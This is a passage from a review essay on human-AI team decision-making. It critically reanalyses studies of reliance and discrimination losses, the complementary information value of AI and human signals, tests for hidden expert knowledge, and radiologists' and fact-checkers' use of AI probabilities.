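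The group that saw shaded words and the group told the program's accuracy had similar reliance losses, but the second group had a smaller discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues presume that people learned something from the accuracy figure about how the program's answers relate to the truth. But the figure was 87% for every review, so people could not tell from it alone which answers were wrong. Knowing it may have led them to overrule the program only when they had a strong reason.

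### A close match, and the wrong explanation

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) chose 20 four-option law school questions so that the AI's accuracy, 65%, would be close to the 67% people had scored in a pilot. About 100 people answered in each condition. Some worked alone, and others saw the AI's answer and confidence, with or without an explanation. The explanation covered the AI's top answer, its top two, or the top two only when the AI was unsure.

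Every assisted group beat the baseline, but explanations did not significantly improve results over showing the AI's confidence alone. Explaining the AI's top answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Bansal and colleagues took this as a sign that explanations lead people to over-rely on the AI.

The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have. But this lowered their performance only slightly, since the mis-reliant benchmark was very close to the rational benchmark in every condition. Most of their shortfall was discrimination loss, which came from following the AI on the wrong questions. An explanation that only made people more skeptical would therefore have recovered little. Guo and colleagues suggest telling people when the AI's answers tend to be right, instead of only describing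 how the AI reached them.

The size of the discrimination loss is less certain than its importance relative to reliance loss. The main analysis used the upper bound on the benchmark, which treats some information loss as avoidable. Repeating it with coarsened signals gave the same pattern. But there were only 20 questions, each with one right answer. A random split of the data can put responses to the same question in both parts, so a benchmark that had in effect memorized which questions the AI got wrong could pass the overfitting test.

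### Probabilities and yes-or-no answers

Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, asked 531 people to predict whether offenders would be re-arrested within three years. For each offender, participants gave a probability and a yes-or-no answer. After judging 14 offenders with feedback, they judged 25 with the help of a program that was right about two-thirds of the time. One group saw the program's probability along with the offender's profile, while the other answered first, then saw the program's probability and could revise.

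Participants often predicted that an offender would be re-arrested even when they put the probability well below 50%. They predicted re-arrest for 59% of offenders, but 42% were re-arrested. After seeing the program's estimate, they moved their probabilities substantially toward it but rarely changed their yes-or-no predictions.

Guo and colleagues scored both probabilities and yes-or-no answers as one minus the squared error and found that people did better with probabilities. But this comparison favors probabilities, because saying 50% for every offender scores 0.75, while answering yes or no by tossing a coin scores 0.5 on average. A more informative finding is that people with the program's help outscored unaided people on probabilities but not on yes-or-no answers.

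A possible reason is that a yes-or-no answer discards small improvements. Suppose a participant lowers the estimated risk of re-arrest from 70% to 55% for an offender who was not re-arrested. The score for the probability rises from 0.51 to 0.70, but if the participant still answers yes, the score for that answer stays at zero. A researcher who recorded only the yes-or-no answers would conclude that the program had no influence.

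Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy between people who answered first and people who saw the program's estimate at once. Guo and colleagues found that the baseline was slightly higher for people who saw the estimate at once, so equal scores meant that those who answered first had done relatively better. In their main analysis, the people who answered first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. But in their appendix, which repeats the analysis with coarsened signals, the other group appears to have relied better on the program, so the difference in reliance is doubtful.

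### How much the split depends on its order

The calculation fixes the person's reliance level and measures how much better they could have chosen when to rely on the AI. An analyst could instead fix the person's ability to tell good advice from bad and measure how much a better reliance level would help. The two methods can give different answers.

The team that follows the AI at random can't tell good advice from bad, so it would do best to always follow the AI. This would raise its accuracy from 78.6% to 80%. If we count this gain first, the team has a reliance loss of 1.4 points and a discrimination loss of 6.25, instead of 0 and 7.6. A reliance loss of zero therefore doesn't mean that people have nothing to gain from following the AI more. A discrimination loss of zero also doesn't mean that they can recognize good advice, since people who accept all of it never have to tell good advice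 from bad.

Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) model the habits behind these losses in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*. In their model, misplaced trust in the AI causes reliance loss, and failing to account for shared evidence causes discrimination loss. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses signal detection theory to estimate how well people distinguish right advice from wrong (d′) separately from their general tendency to accept or reject advice (response bias). Both estimates come from how often people who disagree with the AI adopt its answer when it is right (the hit rate) and when it is wrong (the false alarm rate).

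Cases can be divided by whether the AI was right, but it is a mistake to expect a hit rate of 100% and a false alarm rate of zero. Even the ideal decision-maker in the 75%/80% example has a hit rate of 92% and a false alarm rate of 47.5%, which gives a d′ of about 1.5.

Across ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions, including data from all three research groups above, people adopted the AI's answer in only 34% of the disagreements where it was right and kept their own in 80% of those where it was wrong. These averages imply a d′ of about 0.4, so people had a limited ability to recognize good advice. They also imply that people followed the AI in about 29% of disagreements, although it was right in about 62%.

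Under the signal detection model, people with the same ability would have done best by following the AI in nearly 90% of disagreements. About 34 of every 100 cases were disagreements, and people would have been right in about 21.5 of them instead of 17.5, raising their overall accuracy by about four percentage points. Always following the AI would have achieved most of that gain. This estimate is rough because it treats ten different tasks as one.

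The remedy varies by task. For hotel reviews, Berger and colleagues found that people could have matched or beaten the paper's alternative to AI advice just by following the AI more often. In that alternative, a second person breaks the tie when the first person and the AI disagree. For book reviews, on which people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, people already followed the AI about as often as they should. They could have matched the tiebreaker method only by getting much better at recognizing good advice. This agrees with the reanalysis of the law school questions, where people and the AI were also similarly accurate.

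On average, using a tiebreaker was 4.45 points more accurate than giving people AI advice. It needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. Because the second person's answer is an extra signal, the method can recover some of what counts as information loss for a single person with an AI.

### What the losses require from an experiment

The losses also depend on whether the researcher calculates them for each participant or for a group. Suppose half the participants in the 75%/80% example always follow the AI and half never do. Together they are right 77.5% of the time. The published procedure calculates losses for each person, so the whole shortfall of 8.75 points is reliance loss. If the researcher instead treated everyone as one group that followed the AI in half of all disagreements, 7.9 of those points would appear as discrimination loss. The researcher would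 then try to teach people which advice to accept, even though half of them were rejecting all of it.

Rich signals also cause a problem because overfitting affects the mis-reliant benchmark as well as the rational one. If a researcher treated all 4,000 cases in the example as unique, the estimated rational benchmark would rise to 95%. The estimated mis-reliant benchmark at a reliance level of 72.9% would be 89.5%. The ideal decision-maker, who scores 86.25%, would then appear to have a reliance loss of 5.5 points and a discrimination loss of 3.25 points, although both are really information loss.

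The reliance level is also hard to measure unless participants answer before they see the advice. Only one group answered first, the group in the re-arrest experiment that could revise its answers. In the experiments on hotel reviews and law school questions, different people worked with and without the AI, so a researcher has to infer what an assisted participant would have answered alone from other people's answers.

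Asking people for their own answer first solves this problem but may change how they use the advice. In the re-arrest experiment, people who made their own estimate first ended up closer to the program's estimate than people who saw it from the start. The losses measured in such an experiment may therefore differ from those in a clinic where the AI's output is on the screen when the doctor opens the file.

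A team with no reliance or discrimination loss may still perform poorly, because both losses are calculated with the person's own answers held fixed. Fok and Weld imagine two people, Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 categories with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. The AI's explanations let both of them see at once whether it is right, and they answer for themselves whenever it is wrong. Avery is right 80% of the time alone and 82% with the AI, while Blake is right 50% of the time alone and 55% with it. Both make perfect use of the AI, but Blake is still wrong on 45% of the images. Blake needs training in recognizing the images, which would raise the benchmark.

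## Which available information do people and AI leave unused?

The images contain clues that Blake's answers do not reflect. A researcher must compare a person's or an AI's answers with the other information available at the time to find out what those answers leave out.

### The value of what a decision leaves out

Guo and colleagues measure this with the agent-complementary information value, where an agent is a person, an AI system or a team of both. For a signal V and an agent's decisions D, it is

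ACIV(V; D) = R(D ∪ V) − R(D)

R is the rational benchmark for the signals in brackets, so R(D) is the score an ideal decision-maker would expect from seeing only the agent's decisions, not the agent's own score. Someone who gets every yes-or-no question wrong scores zero, but an ideal decision-maker who knew this would reverse every answer and always be right. The measure excludes errors that a fixed correction could repair and counts only information missing from the decisions.

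In the earlier example, the person's label alone allows 75% accuracy, and adding the AI's label and confidence raises this to 85%, so the AI's complementary value to the person is 10 percentage points. The AI's label and confidence alone allow 80%, so the complementary value of the person's label to the AI is 5 percentage points.

A small value can mean that the signal has little to do with the right answer or that the agent has already used it. A large value means the decisions could be better, but it does not prove the agent overlooked the signal. For example, a forecaster may consider the temperature carefully but report only "rain", whether the chance is 55% or 95%. If the researcher scores probabilities, the temperature will still add information to that report.

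### Estimating the value from past cases

Guo and colleagues fit two statistical models to past cases. One predicts the outcome from the agent's decision alone, and the other from both the decision and the signal. For each case, they find the action with the highest expected payoff under each model's probability, score both actions against the actual outcome, and average the difference in scores across cases.

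Suppose a doctor rules out a disease in a patient who has it. A model that uses only the doctor's decision gives a 20% chance of disease, and a model that also uses an AI's risk score gives 55%. If a right answer earns one point, the first model's action earns 0 and the second's earns 1, so this case adds 1 to the total. If the payoff is instead one minus the squared error, the models earn 0.36 and 0.80, and the case adds 0.44.

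The estimate uses fitted probabilities in place of the true ones, so a poorly calibrated model gives a misleading result. If the model predicts a 55% chance of disease for a group of patients whose real chance is 30%, the simulated decision-maker diagnoses the disease in all of them and is usually wrong. A useful signal can then look worthless or even harmful. Guo and colleagues prove that correcting the simulated decisions for miscalibration could raise the estimate by at most twice the calibration error times the range of the payoff.

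That margin can be large. On a chest X-ray task with payoffs between 0 and 1, the estimated value of the image was 0.108 with gradient boosting (a method that combines many small decision trees), 0.086 with linear regression and 0.076 with a neural network. The calibration errors were 0.026, 0.039 and 0.036, so the theorem allows corrections of 0.05 to 0.08, which range from about half of the estimate to nearly all of it. Guo and colleagues conclude that calibration error is a good guide to the quality of an estimate. Their results only partly support this, because the neural network was better calibrated than the regression but gave a lower value. The network also had the best average payoff of the three, so it should have given the highest value, since each value is an average payoff minus the same baseline. This mismatch may arise because the payoffs and the values come from different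 sets of cases.

A well-calibrated model can still miss the information in an image. For example, a model that always predicts the disease's overall frequency is calibrated but would put the image's value at zero. Researchers should therefore try several kinds of model and test each on new cases. Even if all of them give a low value, the image may contain useful information that they missed.

### The house-price experiment

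To test whether the measure can identify a helpful AI, Guo and colleagues asked 421 people in the United States to estimate the prices of houses sold in Ames, Iowa. Each person estimated 12 prices alone, then revised them after seeing an AI's prediction. They saw six features of each house, but the researchers had disguised two of them, the year of remodeling and the rating of materials and finish, by labeling them "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and altering their scales.

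One AI used all six features and the other used only the four that people could interpret. The researchers added noise to the six-feature AI's data so that the two would be about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%. But the six-feature AI had more potential to help people, with a complementary value of 4.6 points of percentage error, compared with 2.0 for the other.

Some participants saw only the prediction. Others also saw a standard explanation called SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features. For a house built in 1900, it might show "−$7.5K" beside the age. A third group saw SHAP with some features highlighted. The researchers chose the highlights by first collecting other people's unaided estimates, then calculating which features gave the AI's prediction information that those estimates lacked.

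The table shows how many percentage points people's average error fell after they saw the AI.

| | Prediction only | SHAP | SHAP with highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-feature AI | 5.96 | 5.88 | 6.94 |
| Four-feature AI | 6.33 | 6.22 | 5.31 |

The highlights improved on both alternatives by about a point with the six-feature AI, but made the result about a point worse with the four-feature AI. Without highlights, the AI with less complementary value helped people slightly more. Averaged over all explanations, the six-feature AI led by 6.24 to 5.96, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment therefore supports the highlights better than it supports choosing an AI by its complementary value, and it supports the highlights only when the AI has something to add.

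Even the support for the highlights is weaker than the reported p-values of 0.002 and 0.010 suggest. The tests treat a person's 12 estimates as independent, although someone who trusts the AI on one house will probably trust it on the next. Guo and colleagues also say they built the complementarity into the design as a proof of concept. In a real workplace, nobody disguises two of the features, and the person may also have private information.

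They also examined existing data on 1,088 people who gave answers with a confidence before and after seeing an AI's advice on four tasks.

| Task | AI's complementary value | Fall in people's squared error | Fall as a share of the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 0.177 | 0.058 | 33% |
| Sarcasm | 0.163 | 0.037 | 23% |
| Census | 0.115 | 0.014 | 12% |
| Cities | 0.092 | 0.034 | 37% |

Guo and colleagues say that the complementary value predicted the improvement. The evidence is weak because it comes from only four tasks, and people gained more on the cities task than on the census task even though the AI had less to add. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez found that the AI's confidence was best aligned with people's on the cities task. How much of an AI's information people use may depend on this alignment as well as on how much the AI has to add.

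### X-rays and deepfakes

Guo and colleagues applied the measure to chest X-rays from a Boston hospital. The outcome was heart dysfunction, which they defined by two blood tests. They trained five neural networks to predict it from the images and compared the networks with radiologists' written reports. Every network added at least 20% of the total available information value to the reports, and the reports added information to every network.

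One of the five networks was the most informative at every decision threshold, and therefore for every payoff, and another was the least informative. Yet their AUCs, the usual measure, were all between about 0.76 and 0.78.

The 20% figure probably exaggerates what radiologists miss. A rule-based program reduced each report to "positive", "negative" or "uncertain", which removed any finer judgment in the text. The radiologists were also describing an image, not predicting the result of a blood test.

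The deepfake analysis used data from 5,524 people who judged whether videos were genuine or fake, first alone and then with the prediction of an AI that was right about 65% of the time. The researchers defined the total information value as what an ideal decision-maker would gain from everyone's judgments and seven hand-labeled features, such as blurriness or a flickering face. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of that total, which matches its accuracy only by coincidence. People's unaided decisions contained about 15%, and their decisions after seeing the AI's prediction contained about 30%.

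Someone who copied the AI's number for every video would have reached 65%, so people who saw the predictions lost more than half of the information in them. They seem to have moved part of the way toward the AI's answer without knowing when to go further. Most features could have added as much to the assisted decisions as to the unaided ones, so Guo and colleagues suggest that people simply relied on the AI without thinking about the clues in the video. But simple reliance would have brought the assisted decisions much closer to 65%.

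Comparing the videos' features shows where training might help people. In an earlier analysis of the same data, Guo and colleagues found that, of all the features, information about a flickering face could improve people's decisions the most and the AI's predictions the least. The AI already made good use of the flicker, so an explanation that pointed to it could help people. Information about the presence of a person with dark skin could improve the AI's predictions more than people's decisions. That does not make it a good clue to teach, because a feature can predict fakery in one collection of videos only because of how the collection was assembled. The researchers warn against drawing causal or demographic conclusions from it.

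### Testing whether experts know something the data lack

In these analyses, the answer depends on how good the researcher's model is, as it did with the term C in the lens model. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a test that isolates the use of unrecorded facts without modeling the outcome.

If an expert knows nothing useful beyond the recorded features, the expert's judgments are unrelated to the outcomes among cases with the same features. To test this, a researcher finds pairs of cases with identical features and swaps the expert's two judgments in each pair with a probability of one half. Repeating the random swaps gives many shuffled records. If the expert's real record has fewer errors than nearly all the shuffled ones, the expert must have told apart cases that no algorithm limited to those features could distinguish.

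They tested physicians' decisions on whether to admit 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. They compared these decisions with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which adds up points for nine characteristics such as pulse and blood pressure. Admission counted as the correct decision if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or was sent home and readmitted within 30 days. About 42% of the patients had one of these outcomes.

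| Rule | Patients admitted | Decisions that were right | High-risk patients admitted | Low-risk patients admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 86% | 55% | 99% | 76% |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 67% |
| Admit if score is above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 57% |
| Admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 16% |

Physicians were less accurate overall than simple rules, largely because they took care not to send a high-risk patient home. Here "high-risk" means that the patient had one of the outcomes.

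Yet the test found evidence that the physicians used information beyond the nine characteristics. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical scores on all nine, swapping the two patients' decisions added errors in 42 pairs, removed errors in 2, and left the number unchanged in the rest. If the physicians had no extra information, a swap would be as likely to remove errors as to add them, and a split this lopsided would occur less than once in ten billion tries. The physicians may have known, for example, which patients were taking blood thinners, which raise the risk of severe bleeding but are not among the nine characteristics.

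The test shows that the knowledge exists, but not that there is much of it. Each swap that added errors turned two right decisions into two wrong ones. Compared with assigning the same decisions at random within pairs, the physicians therefore avoided about 40 errors among 2,000 patients, or two per hundred. The test also assumes that the decision does not affect the outcome. Alur and colleagues point out that a different specialist usually decides on procedures after admission, which reduces this problem. But a patient in a hospital bed may be more likely to get a procedure than a similar patient at home.

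Exact pairs are rare when patients have many recorded features. The researcher can pair similar patients instead, but then what looks like private knowledge may come from a difference in their recorded features.

### Using judgment where algorithms cannot tell cases apart

Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, replace identical cases with algorithmically indistinguishable ones. They start with a class of algorithms that an organization could realistically use, such as all decision trees with at most five levels of questions. A group of cases is indistinguishable if the predictions of every algorithm in the class are at most weakly related to the outcome within that group. They divide all cases into such groups, then fit a simple regression in each group that predicts the outcome from the expert's judgment. If the expert's judgment is uninformative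 in a group, the regression gives it no weight.

In each group, this method provably has a lower squared error than every algorithm in the class. The gap is at least four times the squared covariance between the expert's judgment and the outcome, apart from a small error that depends on how strictly the groups meet the definition. Suppose half the patients in a group are ill and a doctor is right about 70% of them, whether ill or healthy. The covariance is 0.1 and four times its square is 0.04, so the squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.21. The doctor's average accuracy across all patients doesn't affect this result.

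Alur and colleagues applied the idea to 500 chest X-rays and eight algorithms from a public competition. The task was to detect a partly or fully collapsed lung. Radiologists and algorithms performed about equally well overall. But in 148 cases, or 29.6%, all eight algorithms reported the condition, so their answers could not separate patients who had it from those who did not, while the three radiologists could to some extent. Their reported rates imply that 106 of the 148 patients had the condition, which gives these counts.

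| Who decides | Healthy patients cleared | Sick patients missed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the eight algorithms | 0 of 42 | 0 of 106 | 71.6% |
| Radiologist 1 | 18 | 17 | 72.3% |
| Radiologist 2 | 20 | 29 | 65.5% |
| Radiologist 3 | 8 | 7 | 72.3% |

Alur and colleagues report that the radiologists outperformed every algorithm here, but their correlation measure gives zero to anyone who always returns the same answer. The best radiologists were more accurate than calling every patient positive by one case in 148. Whether their judgment is worth using depends on the payoff. Of the 35 patients Radiologist 1 reported as having no collapse, 17 had one. A clinic that considered a missed case twice as bad as a false alarm should ignore those reports and treat all 148 patients as positive. Radiologist 1's reports are still useful for estimating probabilities, and using them would lower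 the squared error across the 148 patients from 0.203 to 0.187.

The radiologists saw only the X-rays, so they contributed a different reading of the same image, not private facts. The answers counted as correct were the majority view of five other radiologists. If radiologists share certain mistakes, those mistakes count as correct, which favors the three radiologists being tested.

The class of algorithms can be infinite. In another test, people looked at photographs of teams that had attempted an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether each team had succeeded. An algorithm built from shallow decision trees was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the best group of people. But people's guesses still predicted the outcome within every set of photographs that the trees could not tell apart.

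Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, applied this method to the same emergency patients. Grouping the 2,893 patients used for fitting by identical features gave 669 groups, most with only a few members. Grouping patients that shallow decision trees could not tell apart gave seven. Adding the physicians' decisions lowered the squared error on 724 new patients from 0.1442 to 0.1362, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

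For each of the seven groups, a hospital could admit everyone, discharge everyone or let the physician decide, which makes 2,187 possible policies. One of them leaves a single group to physicians and automates 86% of decisions. It admits 53.6% of low-risk patients instead of the physicians' 77.0%, but it admits only 97.4% of high-risk patients, below the 99% that clinical guidelines require. Admitting everyone with a score above 2 gives nearly the same figures, so most of this improvement does not need physicians. The reported results come from the same 724 patients used to compare the policies, so the policies that looked best may do less well on new patients.

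### Designing an AI for the cases people hand over

Sometimes the person either decides alone or hands the whole decision to the AI, and so never sees the AI's output. In *Designing Algorithmic Delegates*, Greenwood, Levy and colleagues (2025) study this arrangement when the person and the AI each see only part of the situation. The person sees only which broad category a case falls into, so they must delegate either every case in a category or none of them.

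Suppose an AI agent can buy things online for someone. The person knows which of four kinds of purchase this is, and the agent can observe which of four market conditions holds. The table, adapted from an existing numerical example, gives the right price to pay for each of the 16 equally likely combinations.

| | Market 1 | Market 2 | Market 3 | Market 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase A | $8 | $0 | $40 | $0 |
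| Purchase B | $0 | $8 | $40 | $0 |
| Purchase C | $40 | $40 | $40 | $40 |
| Purchase D | $8 | $0 | $40 | $0 |

A person working alone does best by paying the average price for each kind of purchase, which is $12 for A, B and D and $40 for C. The designer's obvious choice is an agent that pays the average for each market, which is $14 for A, $12 for B, $40 for C and $10 for D. The person would use this agent for A, B and D and handle C alone, since $40 is always right for C.

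But then the agent never buys C, and including C in its averages only makes it overpay for everything else. An agent that averages over only A, B and D would pay $5.33, $2.67, $40 and $0.

| Who decides | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 204 |
| Agent designed for all purchases, alone | 202 |
| Agent designed for A, B and D, alone | 268 |
| Person with the agent for all purchases | 54.5 |
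| Person with the agent for A, B and D | 5.3 |
| Someone who sees both the purchase and the market | 0 |

The agent that performs worse alone is a much better partner, and Greenwood and colleagues prove that the gap can be arbitrarily large. The last row is the rational benchmark for everything the person and the AI can observe. The remaining 5.3 is the loss from handing over a decision without sharing what the person knows.

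A designer could reach the better agent by releasing the general one, observing which purchases people delegate, and retraining it on those. One round is enough in this example. In general, the process always settles on a design, but that design can be inferior because people who avoid an agent for some purchase give the designer no reason to improve it there. In simulations where the right action was a weighted sum of independent features, the results came close to the best possible as the number of features grew. Finding the best design directly is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large case efficiently, but it is manageable if either the person or the AI has only a few features that the other lacks.

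A company that wants people to use its agent as much as possible may choose a different design. Greenwood and colleagues show that an agent can be good enough that people use it for every kind of case, even though the team would do far better with a specialized one. Their model also assumes that people know which categories the agent would handle better than they would, but a person who has delegated only a few purchases would have to guess.

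## Can real decision-makers reach the benchmark?

To reach the rational benchmark, a person needs to know much more than which purchases to hand over. According to Amin and colleagues, people would have to know how reliable the AI is, how reliable they are themselves, when the two tend to agree, and when each is more likely to be right to combine their own judgment perfectly with the AI's. In most real settings, people know far less than this.

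One of their examples shows how much depends on knowing whether two parties make the same errors. A disease affects 1 patient in 1,000. A doctor and a program each detect 70% of the sick and each raise a false alarm for 1% of the healthy. If one raises an alarm and the other's judgment is unknown, the patient has a 6.5% chance of disease. If both raise an alarm and their errors are independent, the chance is 83%. But if they always raise the alarm for the same patients, the chance is still 6.5%. To find out which is true, a doctor would have to record both judgments for thousands of patients. Among 10,000 patients, both would raise the alarm for about 6 if their errors are independent and about 107 if they always flag the same patients.

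### Measuring people by what they could not know

Hullman and colleagues found that experimenters rarely give participants the knowledge they would need to reach the benchmark. A critic can therefore object that it is unfair to judge participants by the benchmark. The reply is that it measures performance and does not predict behavior.

Even with that reply, a hospital still can't tell whether its doctors reason badly or reason well from mistaken beliefs about the AI. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) measured how far radiologists departed from ideal reasoning, but they explicitly take no position on which explanation is right.

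However, people can avoid some shortfalls without knowing how the AI's evidence overlaps with their own. If they know that the AI's probabilities are calibrated, they can be right 90% of the time on the cases where it reports 90% by copying its answer. If they are right less often than that, they have used the AI badly.

### Radiologists with an AI

Agarwal and colleagues had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients of Stanford's health system. For each possible finding, they estimated its probability and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main results cover two broad findings, a cloudy area in the lungs and an abnormality of the heart or the middle of the chest. Because most chest conditions have no definitive test, the study used the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the right answer.

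Every radiologist saw the X-ray. The experimenters varied whether they also saw an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The AI was trained on 224,316 X-rays and did not use the history. Most radiologists assessed each patient only once. But 33 assessed the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings, and another 35 assessed 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. These repeated readings show how the AI changed the same radiologist's assessment of the same patient.

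The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, with an AUC of 0.85. A simple formula that combined its probability with a radiologist's unaided one reached 0.88, so both contributed useful information. Yet showing radiologists the AI's probabilities did not make them more accurate on average, even though their answers moved 18% closer to the AI's. Showing them the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%.

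Gains and losses cancel out in the average. The AI made radiologists more accurate when it was confident that a finding was absent, and less accurate when it gave an intermediate probability. It also made radiologists more accurate if they had been unsure, and less accurate if they had been confident, correctly or not, that a finding was absent. An ideal decision-maker would not have become less accurate in any of these groups.

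### Too little weight, and evidence counted twice

To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted an equation for how radiologists revise a probability:

log-odds after seeing the AI = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log-odds before)

An ideal radiologist has b = d = 1 and counts as evidence only what the AI's number adds to what the radiologist has already seen. The fitted values were b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI much too little weight. The equation also fitted far better when it measured the AI's evidence as if it were independent of the radiologist's own reading. People who combine sources in this way show correlation neglect. (Agarwal and colleagues use the broader term "signal dependence neglect", because the dependence in their data need not be a simple correlation.)

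Suppose a finding is present in 20% of patients, a radiologist puts the chance at 10% for a particular patient, and the AI reports 40%. Because 40% is above the usual 20%, a radiologist who treats the AI as independent will raise the estimate, to 23% using Bayes' rule or to 16% using the fitted weights. But if the radiologist's 10% already accounts for a faint shadow on the image, and the AI usually reports 60% when it detects such a shadow, then 40% is lower than expected and should make the radiologist *less* suspicious.

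Giving the AI too little weight cannot by itself make decisions worse. A radiologist who underweights good evidence adjusts in the right direction but not far enough, so any decision that changes will improve. The harm that Agarwal and colleagues observed therefore suggests that radiologists ignored the dependence between the AI's evidence and their own. The researchers tested this by grouping the readings by the mistakes that a radiologist who assumed independence would make. In the table, error is the distance between the stated probability and the right answer. The average error was about 0.22.

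| If the radiologist assumes independence, the AI's evidence looks | Share of readings | Change in error with the AI | Change for an ideal radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stronger than it is | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
| Stronger than it is | 52.4% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| To point the wrong way | 22.5% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

When weighted by their shares, the real changes add up to almost nothing (+0.002), while the ideal changes add up to −0.077, which would remove about a third of the error. The −0.077 is an estimate from a fitted model, which assumes that a radiologist's stated probabilities capture everything the radiologist and the AI both took from the image.

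Before the experiment, the radiologists read about the AI's performance, saw 50 sample X-rays with its output, and had to answer comprehension questions correctly. This general material could not show them how the AI's errors overlapped with their own, so they may have neglected the overlap more from ignorance than from bad reasoning. Their underweighting of the AI's predictions is harder to excuse, because they had read that an earlier version of the AI matched or surpassed specialists at Stanford.

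About 48% of the radiologists became more accurate with the AI. Neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would improve, but radiologists who judged their own ability more accurately tended to gain more.

### Deciding when to show the AI's prediction

If people misuse a signal, an organization can withhold it. Agarwal and colleagues compared three ways of handling each X-ray: the AI decides, the radiologist decides without the AI, or the radiologist decides after seeing the AI's probability. They assumed that a radiologist's time costs $10 a patient and found the cheapest policy for a range of assumed costs of a missed finding. For cloudy areas in the lungs, the best policy nearly always assigned a case to the AI alone or the radiologist alone. Even when the assumed cost of a missed finding was extremely high, radiologists took part in only 51% of cases, and in most of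 those they did not see the AI's probability. If the radiologists had been ideal decision-makers, the best policy would have had them work with the AI far more often.

This calculation assumes that radiologists would behave the same way under the new policy. But a radiologist who receives only the cases the AI was uncertain about will learn something about each case from the fact that it was sent to them. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) proposes a method that allows for this. It summarizes people's behavior in one function, V(x), the probability that a person decides correctly after learning that the chance of "yes" is x. The paper calls V a sufficient statistic because, under an assumption discussed below, a designer needs to know nothing else about how people think.

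The AI can always decide alone, in which case it is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. A designer compares this probability with V(x). The table gives values from the experiment, in which people judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, with GPT-4o as the AI.

| AI's probability that the statement is true | Person told this probability is right | AI alone is right | Who should decide |
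|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 73% | 76% | AI |
| 57% | 64% | 57% | Person |
| 81% | 79% | 81% | AI |

Unlike an ideal decision-maker, real people did worse than the AI except when its probability was between about 33% and 69%.

The curve's shape also shows whether to withhold information. Suppose an AI rates 42 statements at 24% and 58 at 81%. People will be right about 64% of the time if it reports only the group average of 57%, and about 76% of the time if it reports the specific number for each statement. The curve in this experiment was convex, meaning that it bends upward like a bowl, and with a convex curve the exact number is never worse than a less precise one. A designer should therefore show people the AI's probability for every case they decide. In a task where a confident AI made people much lazier, the curve could bend the other way, and less precise numbers could help.

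Agarwal and colleagues estimated the curve from 1,501 people who each judged 30 statements. They then predicted how well people would do under several policies and tested the predictions on a new group.

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Accuracy in the test |
|---|---|---|
| People decide, without the AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People decide, seeing the AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide, seeing one of three rough probabilities | 73.2% | 72.5% |
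| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest without its probability | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest, seeing its probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |

The largest misses were 1.6 points for people without the AI and 1.2 points for people who always saw its probability. The best policy was more accurate than letting the AI decide everything (73.3%). Nearly all the benefit came from assigning each case to the right decision-maker. Showing people the AI's probability on the uncertain cases added only 0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

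In the same results, a statistical classifier that estimated the benchmark by combining people's stated probabilities with the AI's was right 75.3% of the time, compared with 73.3% for the people. People did as well as the classifier when the AI was uncertain but worse when it was confident. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that at least 7.7% of people's errors came from combining the evidence badly. The true benchmark may be higher, because people may have known more than their stated probabilities expressed.

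Ignorance is a weaker explanation here than in radiology. The experimenters told participants that the AI was calibrated, checked that they had understood, and showed them the right answer after every statement. Participants could have improved their accuracy by copying the AI when it was confident, which required no knowledge of overlap. Practice during the session made them faster but hardly changed the curve.

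Participants were overconfident. Of the statements they rated as definitely false, 29% were true. An unplanned analysis suggests that they gave the AI about the right weight but gave their own judgment too much. The radiologists, by contrast, gave the AI much too little weight. Similar errors can evidently have different causes, so telling fact-checkers to trust the AI more may not be the best way to help them.

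The method assumes that accuracy depends only on the probability people learn, not on which cases it comes from. This assumption fails if people and the AI find the same cases easy. People who saw nothing from the AI did better than predicted, probably because the statements the AI was sure about were slightly easier for them too. In this experiment, the correlation between people's unaided probabilities and the AI's was only 0.20 among false statements and 0.13 among true ones. The assumption is riskier in radiology, where the radiologist and the AI read the same image.

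### Information gained, minus a penalty

V(x) describes only how people perform, and Amin and colleagues model why. For squared error and similar measures, they prove that the benefit of assistance equals the marginal value of the AI's information minus a penalty for misusing it. Under squared error, the penalty is the average squared distance between the person's answer and the ideal answer. If the penalty exceeds the marginal value, the person would do better without the AI.

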